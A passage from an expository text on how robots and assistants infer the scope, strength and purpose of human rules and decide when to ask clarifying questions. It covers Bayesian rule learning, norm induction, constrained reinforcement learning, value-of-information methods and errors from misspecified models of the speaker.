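The examples therefore favour the narrow rule by 64 to 1. If the broad rule were true, all three would be unlikely to fall in the same quarter of it by chance. Psychologists call this the *size principle*. A strong prior can offset it. For example, a learner who began by thinking the broad rule ten times as probable would now favour the narrow one by only 6.4 to 1. A single example outside the narrow rule refutes that rule.

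Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that the size principle, which also helps explain word learning, can account for the subtle distinctions people draw between moral rules. Rival theories attribute these distinctions to emotion or to an innate moral grammar.

The calculation assumes that the teacher chose the examples. But if the robot goes round the house picking things up and its owner objects when it breaks her rule, the robot has chosen them. She would object to its handling of three vases under either rule, so her objections don't favour the narrow one. The robot learns about the rule's scope from her silence instead. If she notices and objects to 90 per cent of violations, and says nothing when it picks up a wine glass, the odds that her rule doesn't cover glasses rise tenfold.

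### The act or its result

An *act-based* rule forbids causing an outcome but not letting it happen, while a *consequence-based* rule forbids both. If "don't break the vase" is act-based, a robot may stand by while a cat knocks the vase off the shelf. If it is consequence-based, the robot should try to catch the vase.

The act-based rule has fewer possible violations, so the size principle favours it when every example shows someone causing the outcome. But one example has a small effect. If half the violations of the consequence-based rule consist of letting the outcome happen, one example of someone causing it doubles the odds on the act-based rule, so a learner who started with even odds would give that rule a probability of 0.67.

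People seem to draw a stronger conclusion than this. In experiments by Nichols and colleagues, described in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017), participants inferred an act-based rule from a single example of somebody intentionally causing the outcome. Ayars and Nichols propose that people form an *overhypothesis*, a general belief about what rules are like, from the rules they already know. Most of those are act-based, so people expect the next one to be act-based too. An alternative explanation is that people have an innate bias towards such rules.

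Suppose a learner starts out treating every possible share of act-based rules as equally likely, then learns nine rules that are all act-based. She should assign a probability of 10/11 to the tenth being act-based too, and one example of somebody causing the outcome raises this to 0.95. If the first nine rules had all been consequence-based, the same example would have left her at 0.17. A robot could likewise learn from a household's existing rules how to interpret a new one.

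### An absolute limit or a price

A designer can represent a prohibition as a penalty in the reward, but an agent that maximises reward will then break the prohibition whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) also warn, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, that large penalties can destabilise training and produce agents that do not move.

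The alternative they use is a *constrained* Markov decision process, which keeps violations separate from the reward. A cost function counts the violations, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy:

expected total cost ≤ h

The cost function represents the scope of the rule, and the threshold h represents its strength. If h is zero, no reward can justify a violation. If h is above zero, the limit applies only to the average cost across runs, so a robot with h = 1 could break the rule ten times in one run out of ten and never in the others.

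A robot can infer a rule's strength from what people give up in order to keep it. Suppose it sees that its owner doesn't walk on the lawn, and it wants to know whether doing so would cost her 2 or 10. With β = 1, the Boltzmann rule predicts:

| Value of the short cut across the lawn | Probability that she keeps off if the cost is 2 | Probability that she keeps off if the cost is 10 | Odds in favour of 10 when she keeps off |
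|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 21 |

When someone keeps off the grass, it is strong evidence of a strict rule if she is late for a train, but very little evidence if she is in no hurry.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns both the cost function and the threshold from people's preferences. The learned constraint only has to allow the same behaviour as the true one. Doubling every cost and the threshold, for example, would not change which behaviour is allowed.

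### Why the speaker mentioned it

People don't usually forbid things they think nobody would do. When the owner says "Don't use the back door", the robot learns that she wants it to avoid that door and that she thought it might otherwise use it. Similarly, in the lake example, "no water" suggested that the speaker wanted the robot to move, since she could have said "stay".

A simple model of the speaker shows what the robot can infer. Let q be the probability she gives to the robot doing the act if she says nothing, h the harm it would do, and k the effort of speaking. She issues the prohibition if:

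q · h > k

If a speaker thinks there is an even chance that a robot will walk on the rug, she will tell it not to as long as the harm is more than twice the effort of speaking. If she thinks the chance is 1 in 100, she will speak only if the harm is more than 100 times the effort. An unexpected prohibition is therefore a sign of serious harm. It may also be a sign that the speaker knows something that makes the act more likely than it seems, for example that only the back door is unlocked.

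Silence is informative in the same way. If she says nothing about the rug, the robot can conclude that walking on it would do little harm. But an act she thought had a one-in-a-million chance of happening could do almost any amount of harm, even if she didn't mention it.

### Is everything else allowed?

In *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, Gaus and Nichols (2017) tested what people infer about acts that no rule mentions. They contrast *natural liberty*, the principle that whatever the rules don't forbid is allowed, with *residual prohibition*, the principle that whatever the rules don't permit is forbidden. Some participants learned prohibitions and others learned permissions.

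In the first two studies, with 114 and 49 people, those who had learned prohibitions tended to assume natural liberty, while those who had learned permissions gave answers no different from chance. In a later study with 93 people, the two groups differed sharply, and the permission group leaned towards residual prohibition. People who had learned both kinds of rule were closer to the prohibition group.

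Several participants explained their answers by what a teacher would have told them. In a story about where squeaky mice may go, they reasoned that if the green barn had been off limits, there would have been a rule about it. They were drawing an inference from what the teacher could have said but didn't. Suppose an act is as likely to be forbidden as not, and a teacher who lists prohibitions mentions each forbidden act 80 per cent of the time. If she doesn't mention the act, the probability that it is forbidden falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17. If she instead lists permissions just as thoroughly, the probability that an unmentioned act is permitted falls to 0.17.

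This inference depends on how likely the teacher was to foresee the act. If the act is so unusual that she would have thought of it only 10 per cent of the time, her silence lowers the probability that it is forbidden from 0.5 to just 0.47. Gaus and Nichols give an example from cricket. In February 1981, New Zealand needed six runs off the last ball to tie a one-day match against Australia. The Australian captain, Greg Chappell, told his brother Trevor to roll the ball along the ground so that the batsman couldn't hit it over the boundary. Officials held that the rules allowed this, but it caused an uproar that drew in the Australian prime minister.

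Gaus and Nichols argue that natural liberty suits open societies because it lets people explore new circumstances without first getting permission. For a robot, however, the evidence for permission is weakest in new circumstances, because the speaker is least likely to have thought of them. A robot could reasonably assume permission for familiar or harmless acts and be more careful with unfamiliar acts that could do a lot of damage.

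### Learning what belongs to whom

In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018) built a robot that learns from reprimands. Their example is a cleaning robot that picks up a mug and hears, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The speaker has told the robot that the mug is Casey's and that this is why it shouldn't pick it up, so the robot can infer a general rule about Casey's things.

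The system stores rules in logical form, such as "forbid throwing away if owned by anyone". It also stores permissions for particular objects and a probability for each possible owner of each object. It assumes an action is allowed unless a rule forbids it. People can state a rule directly or correct the robot case by case. When they correct it case by case, the system searches for a rule that covers the forbidden objects and few of the allowed ones.

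When a person states a rule, the system assumes that the rule may have an unstated condition but is no broader than she said. "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "don't touch my stuff while I'm using it", but it hardly ever means "don't touch anybody's stuff". Tan and colleagues base this assumption on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, by which speakers say as much as the listener needs and stay relevant. The system therefore narrows a stated rule that conflicts with permissions it has already received.

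The robot can also use its rules to infer who owns something. Suppose it gives a block a 0.3 probability of being owned, and its only rule about throwing things away is not to throw away owned objects. If somebody stops it from throwing the block away, Bayes' rule raises the probability of ownership to 1. If the block is red and another rule forbids throwing away red objects, that rule already explains the prohibition, so the probability stays at 0.3. But the robot may instead be missing a rule. As a heuristic, Tan and colleagues have it look for new rules if more than 10 per cent of the permissions it has received conflict with its current ones, and otherwise update its beliefs about ownership.

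In simulations with 20 blocks and three possible owners, the robot learned one rule for each of three actions. When it knew every owner and received a permission for every block, its rules were right 99.5 per cent of the time. With permissions for a quarter of the blocks and uncertain ownership, they were right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. When it was asked to throw away everything it was allowed to, it made an average of 6.3 mistakes across the 20 blocks, while a robot that learned nothing would have made 15.

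In a demonstration, a user stopped a real robot from throwing away a red object by saying, "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot then left his other red objects alone and refused when a second person asked it to throw one away. But when the second person claimed to be that object's only owner, the robot accepted the claim and threw it away. The system had no model of why somebody might make a false claim.

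### Learning norms by watching others

Many rules are never stated. A *norm* is a rule that members of a group generally follow and expect each other to follow. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, studied how a newcomer could infer a group's norms from its behaviour. Their model is a *Markov game*, which extends a Markov decision process to several agents, each with their own rewards. The newcomer assumes that everyone else knows the norms, shares them and loses some reward by breaking them.

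Under this assumption, an agent who passes up something she would like provides evidence of a norm. Suppose an agent takes any apple within reach 90 per cent of the time if there is no norm against it and 10 per cent of the time if there is. Each time somebody leaves an apple on a neighbour's land, the odds that a norm forbids taking it rise ninefold. Because everybody follows the same norms, the newcomer can combine evidence from the whole group.

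The agents in the simulation picked apples, which grew more slowly as a nearby river became polluted. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including a ban on taking apples from other agents' land and a duty for cleaners to clean the river once it was more than 30 per cent polluted. A newcomer considered 68 possible norms while watching and taking part for 300 steps. On average, it became at least 95 per cent confident of 83 per cent of the real norms. Earlier methods, which learned habits from punishment instead of inferring rules, needed millions of steps.

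The newcomer also adopted many norms that didn't exist. Of the norms it was confident about, only 32 per cent were real, and when the group followed just one norm, the figure was 6 per cent. Some false norms came from accidents of the environment. The cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so nobody ever moved when it was more than 55 per cent polluted, and the newcomer concluded that moving was forbidden then. The temporal-logic learner made a similar error when it mistook a habit of placing forks before spoons for a requirement.

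Others came from a shortcut in the calculation. Considering every combination of 68 norms is impractical, so the newcomer updated its belief in each norm separately. If the group had a rule about cleaning the river at 30 per cent pollution, the resulting behaviour also supported a rule about cleaning it at 40 per cent, even though the first rule already explained that behaviour.

The newcomer made the opposite mistake with a duty for farmers to pay their cleaners in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, so after 300 steps the newcomer gave this norm a probability of only 0.4. It couldn't tell whether the duty was hard to fulfil or didn't exist.

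In another experiment, old agents died and new ones replaced them. The group's prohibitions survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Its duties could die out even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because only agents in a particular role performed them. When three agents started with no norms, they tried out possible norms, learned from each other's behaviour and eventually converged on a shared set. Many of these norms served no purpose, but the agents kept following them because they had a built-in motive to comply with any norm they believed in.

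A single sentence from an experienced agent could have corrected most of these errors. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that a language model could let agents learn from such sentences by estimating the probability of each set of norms given a piece of text.

### Constraints stated in language

Yang and colleagues trained an agent to follow prohibitions that people wrote in their own words. Online workers wrote 984 constraints for a grid world and 2,381 for a simulated robot. Some limited the number of violations ("Lava hurts a lot, but you have special shoes", where the shoes work up to five times). Others set a minimum distance from something, and others took effect only after an event, such as a ban on walking on water after walking on grass.

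Yang and colleagues' agent has two parts. The first reads the constraint and produces a map of the forbidden squares and a threshold for the number of violations, which correspond to the constraint's scope and strength. The second chooses actions. Because the two parts are separate, the agent can apply what it learned about prohibitions to a new task. In tests with new rewards and unfamiliar wordings, it earned up to 11 times as much reward as the methods it was compared with and had up to 1.8 times fewer violations. Yang and colleagues nevertheless consider the problem far from solved.

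The first part produces a single interpretation, without probabilities for other thresholds. Training it also required the correct map and threshold for each constraint. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) removed that requirement by using language models to estimate the costs. *From Text to Trajectory* (2024) handles different kinds of constraint in one framework and identifies the steps responsible for a violation. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) applies the approach to agents whose actions are text, with rules such as "Do not reveal private data".

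*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) enforces prohibitions as strict limits while a robot is moving. GPT-4o translates each prohibition into a template with fields for the object, the distance to keep and the maximum speed. The robot then simulates its next movements and overrides its planned route if that route would break a limit. In 60 attempts, GPT-4o translated the command correctly 52 times and asked for clarification the other eight. It could also turn a description, "Fruits can fall from the trees", into a constraint.

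A robot can also fail by reading a prohibition too broadly. A rival method often marked too large an area as forbidden, which kept the robot from reaching its goal in time in 45 per cent of simulated trials with no-go areas, compared with 5 per cent for Feng and colleagues' method.

Robots that map words directly to movements can miss a prohibition. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that hears "Give me a tool, except the knife" and hands over the knife. They tested robot policies trained only on positive instructions. The policy that did best on positive instructions succeeded 93 per cent of the time on those, but only 2.6 per cent of the time on instructions with an exclusion.

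To fix this, Li and colleagues paired each such instruction with positive instructions that would satisfy it and one that would violate it. For example, they matched "Place any food except the chips on the plate" with instructions to place the hamburger or the fries. They then trained a small added network to make the robot's internal response to the exclusion resemble its response to an allowed alternative. Success on exclusions rose to 88 per cent in simulation, and from 12 to 89 per cent on a real robot arm, with almost no loss on positive instructions. The method adapts a robot to a chosen set of exclusions, each part of a task, so the results don't show that it would understand a general rule like "never hand anyone a knife".

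### When a rule should yield to its purpose

Suppose the owner says "Don't open the oven" and goes out, and the robot later detects burning. She may have wanted to protect a soufflé, in which case opening the oven now would save the dinner, worth 10 to her. Or the door may be faulty, and opening it could injure somebody, a harm of 50. If the robot gives the soufflé explanation a probability of 0.8, opening the door has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50, or −2, so it should keep the door shut even though the rule has probably lost its purpose. It should open the door only if the probability of that explanation is above 0.83. This calculation doesn't apply if the rule is absolute.

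Working out the purpose of every rule would take a lot of time and computation. Oldenburg and Tan's agents simply follow the norms they have learned, but the paper suggests that future ones should copy how people seem to manage: follow learned rules in familiar situations, adjust them in new ones, and agree on new rules when that is worth the trouble. *Resource rational contractualism*, a theory of moral psychology, also gives agreement a central role. It starts from the idea that people's moral thinking may be organised around finding and keeping mutually beneficial agreements, whereas most earlier research concentrated on forbidden acts or on the value of outcomes. On this view, the robot should ask whether the people affected by the rule would accept an exception. For the oven, that includes anybody the door might injure, not just the owner. (Whether a rule can bind apart from the preferences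 behind it is a question for later.)

The robot's hypothesis space must also include the rule's true purpose. A robot that drops any rule whose purpose it can't identify would make the same mistake as the one that took the short way past the nursery. The robot should therefore reserve some probability for reasons it hasn't thought of, and the more harm those could involve, the larger the gain it should require before making an exception.

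## Acting on an uncertain reading: hedging and asking

In the oven example, the robot could only open the door or leave it shut. If it could also phone the owner, it might do better to ask her what the rule was for. Whether it should call depends on how sure it is of her reasons, how bad a mistake would be, and how much she would mind being disturbed, so it can't decide from its posterior alone.

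### Two pans in the cellar

Suppose a cook sends a robot to the cellar for "the pan". Judging by what she is making, the robot gives the frying pan a probability of 0.7 and the roasting pan 0.3. Bringing the wrong one would delay her by ten minutes, and going back upstairs to ask would delay her by two. The robot could also carry both pans, which would slow it down by 1.8 minutes whichever one she wants.

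| Action | Cost if she wants the frying pan | Cost if she wants the roasting pan | Expected cost | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the frying pan | 0 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Bring the roasting pan | 10 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Ask first | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bring both | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

A robot that acts on the most probable goal brings the frying pan, even if a mistake would waste ten hours. A robot that minimises the expected time lost asks which pan is wanted when its only other option is to bring one, and brings both when it can. A robot that avoids the worst case also brings both. If the probability of the frying pan were 0.99, bringing it alone would lose only 0.1 minutes on average, but the worst-case robot would still carry both, and a robot that asked whenever it was unsure would still climb the stairs to ask.

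With p for the probability of the likelier goal, L for the cost of a mistake and c for the cost of a question that settles the matter, asking is better than acting at once if:

(1 − p) · L > c

For the pans, this means asking when p is below 0.8. If bringing the wrong pan wasted 50 minutes, the threshold would rise to 0.96. If it wasted four minutes or less, asking would never be better, because the likelier pan always has a probability of at least one half. Bringing both pans always takes less time than asking, and it is better than bringing one as long as p is below 0.82.

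Interface designers faced this choice long before designers of household robots did. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability and on the costs and benefits of acting, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. DWIM had made a similar choice based on its confidence alone. LookOut could also hedge by showing the whole week when it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, which left the user close to the right day.

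### Helping with several goals at once

Carrying both pans is a *hedge*, an action that works reasonably well for several goals. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, studied hedges with people using a robot arm. In one experiment, the user steered a fork towards a bite of food with a joystick while the robot tried to help. The usual approach is to predict the user's goal and start helping once that goal is probable enough. With this approach, the task took 29.4 seconds on average, and the robot helped for only 31 per cent of the time.

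Their own method instead minimised the expected cost over all the bites. It turned the fork the right way and moved it towards the whole group, then headed for one bite as the user's steering made the goal clearer. Users finished the feeding task faster, with less joystick input, and preferred this method. In a simpler grasping task they were also faster but had no clear preference.

A robot can't always hedge. If its hand is some way back from two objects, moving forward helps with both, but if its hand is directly between them, moving towards one takes it away from the other. When a person and a robot wrapped gifts together, hedging meant that people spent less time idle and collided with the robot less often. But the team didn't consistently finish sooner, because a robot that waited until it was sure could use a better motion planner.

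### The value of information

If the robot can bring only one pan, acting at once costs 3 minutes on average, while acting after the cook's answer costs nothing beyond the question itself. The answer is therefore worth 3 minutes, and after paying 2 for the question, the robot is 1 minute better off. This gain in the expected result of the decision, before subtracting the cost of asking, is called the *value of information*. In general, with b for the robot's current beliefs, y for a possible answer to the question q, and C for the expected cost of the best action available:

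value of q = C(b) − Σ P(y | q, b) · C(b after y)

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula with utilities instead of costs. The value of an answer can't be negative if the robot's model is right, because after any answer the robot can still do what it would have done without asking. The value also depends on what else the robot can do. If it can carry both pans, acting at once costs only 1.8 minutes, so the answer is worth 1.8 minutes, less than the cost of asking.

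Many systems instead choose the question with the highest expected *information gain*, meaning the one expected to reduce uncertainty most. This can lead to pointless questions. If there are two identical frying pans, asking which one the cook wants might resolve a full bit of uncertainty, but her answer wouldn't improve dinner. By contrast, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a guest is allergic to something in a dish, and that serving it to him would then reduce the reward by 100. Asking about the ingredients would resolve only 0.29 bits, but it raises the expected reward by 5 if the system would otherwise serve the dish.

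### Planners that never ask

Finding the best sequence of questions and actions is usually intractable. A common shortcut, *QMDP*, comes from Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling's *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (1995). It calculates the value of each action under each goal as if the robot would know the goal from the next step onwards, then averages these values using the current probabilities of the goals. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes this as assuming that all partial observability disappears after a single step.

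Suppose the robot can also wait in the cellar for a minute, which gives it no new information. QMDP assumes that the robot will know the right pan after any step, so it assigns a penalty of 1 to waiting and 2 to asking. The robot therefore waits. A minute later its beliefs are the same, so it waits again, and it could continue all evening. If it had no low-penalty step that committed it to neither pan, a QMDP robot would ask, because asking has a penalty of 2 and bringing the frying pan has a penalty of 3. But most robots can wait or take a small step that doesn't commit them, so in practice QMDP gives them little reason to accept a penalty for information.

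Javdani and colleagues used QMDP anyway. Their user steers continuously, so the robot keeps learning about her goal without having to ask, and they cite evidence that people get frustrated when a system treats them as an oracle. The shortcut suits a robot whose user is always giving it new evidence much better than it suits a robot in the cellar. The rule CLIPS uses to choose how to help has the same weakness.

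### BALI

The cooking robot of Ghose and colleagues does ask questions. Their method is called BALI, for Bidirectional Action–Language Inference. They describe it as asking only when the expected information gain outweighs the cost of interrupting, but its rule for when to ask is simpler. It uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one goal is certain and highest when all the goals are equally likely. With n for the number of plausible goals, the robot asks if:

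entropy / log n > cost of interrupting now

The penalty for asking is highest just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum, which discourages the robot from asking several questions in a row. The robot uses expected information gain only to choose which question to ask. To tell oatmeal from a parfait, for example, it might ask whether the dish should be warm or chilled.

The left-hand side is always between 0 and 1, and for the two pans it is 0.88. It would still be 0.88 if bringing the wrong pan wasted ten seconds instead of ten minutes, because the rule doesn't depend on how bad a mistake would be.

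In each of the 967 simulated meals described earlier, the person took the right steps for one of 30 recipes and gave two preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast". The robot didn't have the list of recipes. Asking an average of 1.9 questions per meal raised the accuracy of its best guess from 57.5 per cent to 75.2 per cent with a small language model and 78.9 per cent with a larger one. The number of unnecessary steps fell from 4.9 to 4.1 with the small model and 3.1 with the larger one. When language models chose each action directly, without keeping track of possible goals, the small model caused 13.1 unnecessary steps and the larger one 11.4.

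With the small model, each question therefore saved less than half a step. One likely reason is that many dishes start with the same steps, so the robot can often help without knowing which dish it is making. The paper also reports that the robot's last wrong guess came 6 to 7 per cent of the way through a meal, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy below 80 per cent.

In a separate test, where the robot knew all 30 recipes and many ways of cooking each, asking an average of 1.2 questions raised its accuracy from 68 to 95 per cent and removed the few unnecessary steps that remained. Three people from the research group who hadn't worked on the project tried a real robot arm. When one asked for "something healthy", the robot asked whether to use a pan or a bowl and learned from the answer that the dish was a salad. The robot took 12 to 14 seconds to work out each step.

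### Language models that put a value on their questions

Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the probability of each thing a user might want and predict how she would answer each question. The system then asked the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking, or acted if no question was worth asking. They tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. In 18 of 20 conditions, the method matched or beat the best of the simpler methods, which included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's reported confidence was high enough. It did so without tuning, even though the researchers had tuned the simpler methods for each condition.

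The table shows the results for Gemini in a test that combined animal guessing, where a correct answer earned 1, with medical diagnosis, where it earned 10:

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

When questions carried the highest penalty, the best method was to ask none. An agent with accurate estimates should do at least that well on average, since it asks only when it expects to benefit. So unless the result was due to chance, the model overestimated the benefit of asking. Its probabilities were in fact less reliable for diseases than for animals.

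Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, also consider that the user may correct the agent afterwards. In their method, REVOIR, a language model proposes several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then simulates her answer to each possible question and, if she can correct mistakes, her response to each possible action. When mistakes are easy to correct, acting on a guess can be the better way to find out what she wants. If swapping the wrong pan took only four minutes, for example, the robot would lose 1.2 minutes on average by bringing the frying pan and 2 by asking.

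The tests used ambiguous factual questions and simulated users. When users could correct the answers, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods. In tests with GPT-5.4-mini, methods based on information gain or an uncertainty threshold were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

The second test was a simulated kitchen, where the agent had to cook while respecting preferences it hadn't been told, such as "use non-dairy milk". REVOIR satisfied 56.0 per cent of new users' preferences when its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 49.5 per cent, about the same as an agent that always asked, but REVOIR asked only about an eleventh as many questions.

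Both methods look only one question ahead, so they can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose there are four equally likely pans, choosing the wrong one loses 10 units of reward, and each yes-or-no question loses 3. Guessing immediately loses 7.5 on average. One question rules out two pans and reduces the average loss from guessing to 5, but asking it brings the total to 8, so the agent guesses without asking. Two questions would identify the pan for a total loss of 6.

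### Noisy answers, uncertain costs and false confidence

The calculation for the pans assumed that the cook's answer would always be correct. If she answers correctly only 90 per cent of the time, perhaps because she mishears the question, the robot will still bring the wrong pan one time in ten. The answer is then worth 2 minutes instead of 3, just enough to make up for the trouble of asking. At 80 per cent it is worth 1 minute, and at 70 per cent it is worth nothing, because even if she says "roasting pan", the frying pan is still just as likely. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that their method coped reasonably well with a simulated inattentive user, but they have not yet tested it with real people.

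The harm of an interruption is hard to measure in the same units as the harm of a mistake. BALI bases the penalty for asking on the time since the last question, REVOIR bases it on the length of the messages, and Dong and colleagues use a fixed penalty per question, though they concede that modelling the real burden on people is an open problem. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) counts the interruption separately from the time the person spends answering, and also counts delay and the agent's own search for the answer. The same question can also be more disruptive at a bad moment. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do a task. Another approach is to let users limit the effort they spend on questions, and *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) explores how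 to train assistants to work within that limit.

An overconfident robot may see no reason to ask. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure that the cook wants the frying pan, but in cases like this it is right only 70 per cent of the time. It expects to lose half a minute on average by acting on its reading, so it brings only the frying pan, without asking, and loses three minutes on average. The worst-case robot would still carry both pans, since it ignores the probabilities. But if the cook wanted a wok and the robot had never considered one, both pans would be wrong. The next section explains how a posterior comes to be wrong.

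## What commands cannot reveal, and errors from a wrong model of the speaker

A robot could hear a cook ask for forks at every dinner for a year and still not know how much she cares about them. In the dinner-table example, forks are worth 1 more than spoons when the meal is roast, and with β = 1 she asks for them 73.1 per cent of the time. She would ask for them exactly as often if they were worth 10 more and β were 0.1, because, as in the order model, the probability of each order depends only on the product of reward and β.

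A strong preference expressed carelessly therefore looks the same to the robot as a weak preference expressed carefully. The robot's prior may favour one of the two, but no further order will change the odds between them. This doesn't affect a choice between forks and spoons, because forks are the better choice either way, but it matters when the robot has to weigh the cutlery against something else. If being asked a question lowers the cook's reward by 2, asking is never worthwhile when a wrong guess would lower it by 1, but it may be when a wrong guess would lower it by 10.

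Knowing β removes this ambiguity but leaves others. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give the full list for a Boltzmann-rational person in a single environment. Her behaviour there can't reveal two kinds of change to her reward function:

- *Potential shaping* gives each state s a value Φ(s) and adds γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount on later rewards. For example, the robot might get a bonus for opening the cutlery drawer and have to pay it back later. Over a whole trajectory the additions cancel out, apart from an amount that depends only on the starting state.
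- *Redistribution* moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. Suppose a drinks machine has one button, which produces tea or coffee equally often. Somebody who values each drink at 1 will tell the robot to press it just as often as somebody who values tea at 2 and coffee at 0.

Neither change affects how the reward function ranks policies in that environment, so a robot with the right model and enough data will still learn what to do there. But if the robot moves to a kitchen where it can choose the drink, it will need to know which of the two people it is serving. It can learn this only from choices she makes where tea and coffee come separately.

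### Preferences and irrationality

So far, the robot has had the right model of how the speaker chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what it could learn without one. They use *planner* to mean whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including her biases. The robot observes only the behaviour, and many combinations of planner and reward function would produce it. A cook who asks for forks 73 per cent of the time may want forks and have a β of 1. She may instead want spoons and have a β of −1, so she tends to ask for what she wants less. Or she may not care, and say "forks" that often out of habit.

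Every reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner might ignore the reward function. So even a robot that could predict everything the cook would ever do could not rule out any objective. Whatever policy the robot followed, its regret under some objective would be at least half the maximum possible.

A simplicity prior seems a natural remedy, since the backwards cook sounds far-fetched. The main result of the paper is that it doesn't help. The argument measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward function together:

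1. Running the planner on the reward function produces the person's behaviour. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
2. Some useless pairs are hardly longer than that. One combines a planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that maximises immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
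3. Given a sensible pair, reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function takes only a few extra symbols. The result predicts the same behaviour but has the opposite objective.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic pair would be longer than the useless ones, because it would have to specify each bias in detail. For example, an irrelevant number can influence how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their proofs assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short.

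To get an answer, the robot needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the reward function or the planner that can't come from observation alone. The Boltzmann rule with a positive β is one such assumption, and it rules out the backwards cook by assuming that people tend to choose what is better for them. Speech doesn't remove the need for such an assumption. If the cook adds "I really do want forks", that statement is also behaviour, and a backwards cook would say it when she wanted spoons.

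Looking inside the decision process might help. In another of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money, or Bob's confidence may have convinced her that his hand is better, and she wants to lose to flatter him. If she were a computer program, an observer could inspect her code to see whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. But the observer would first have to know what the variables stand for, and nobody can yet read a human brain in this way.

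Another approach is to learn the planner from data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that attempts to learn it separately from the reward function ran into serious practical difficulties. Most systems instead use an assumed model of the speaker, despite the errors this introduces.

### Options the speaker didn't have

Suppose somebody in a café orders tea, and a robot wants to know whether she prefers tea or coffee. With β = 1, the Boltzmann rule gives:

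| | Reward of coffee, tea, water | Probability of ordering tea if there is no coffee | Probability of ordering tea if there is coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea-lover | 1, 2, 0 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Coffee-lover | 2, 1, 0 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

If the café had no coffee and the two preferences were equally likely beforehand, her order raises the probability that she prefers tea to only 0.55. A robot that wrongly believes she could have had coffee raises it to 0.73.

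More data can make this worse. After five orders for tea, the first robot assigns a probability of 0.72 to her preferring tea, and the second assigns 0.99. If she really prefers coffee, the first robot will eventually find out, because she settles for water more often than a tea-lover would. The second robot learns nothing from an order for water because it considers that order equally unlikely from a tea-lover and a coffee-lover, so further orders for tea only make it more confident that she prefers tea.

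Commands create the same risk. A visitor who tells a robot to carry a box up the stairs may not know there is a lift, and the robot could conclude that she dislikes lifts. Designers still have to specify such alternatives themselves. In their 2025 experiments, Metz and colleagues wrote out a choice set and a grounding for each type of feedback.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, compared different errors of this kind. A simulated person demonstrated the best route available to her through a grid world with lava, and the robot inferred her reward function using a different set of routes. The table shows how much reward the robot lost on average, compared with a robot that knew the real set:

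| Best route of all | Error in the robot's set | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Available to the person | Leaves out real options | 0.04 |
| Available to the person | Adds false options | −0.04 |
| Available to the person | Both | 0.00 |
| Not available to the person | Adds false options | 0.23 |
| Not available to the person | Both | 2.06 |

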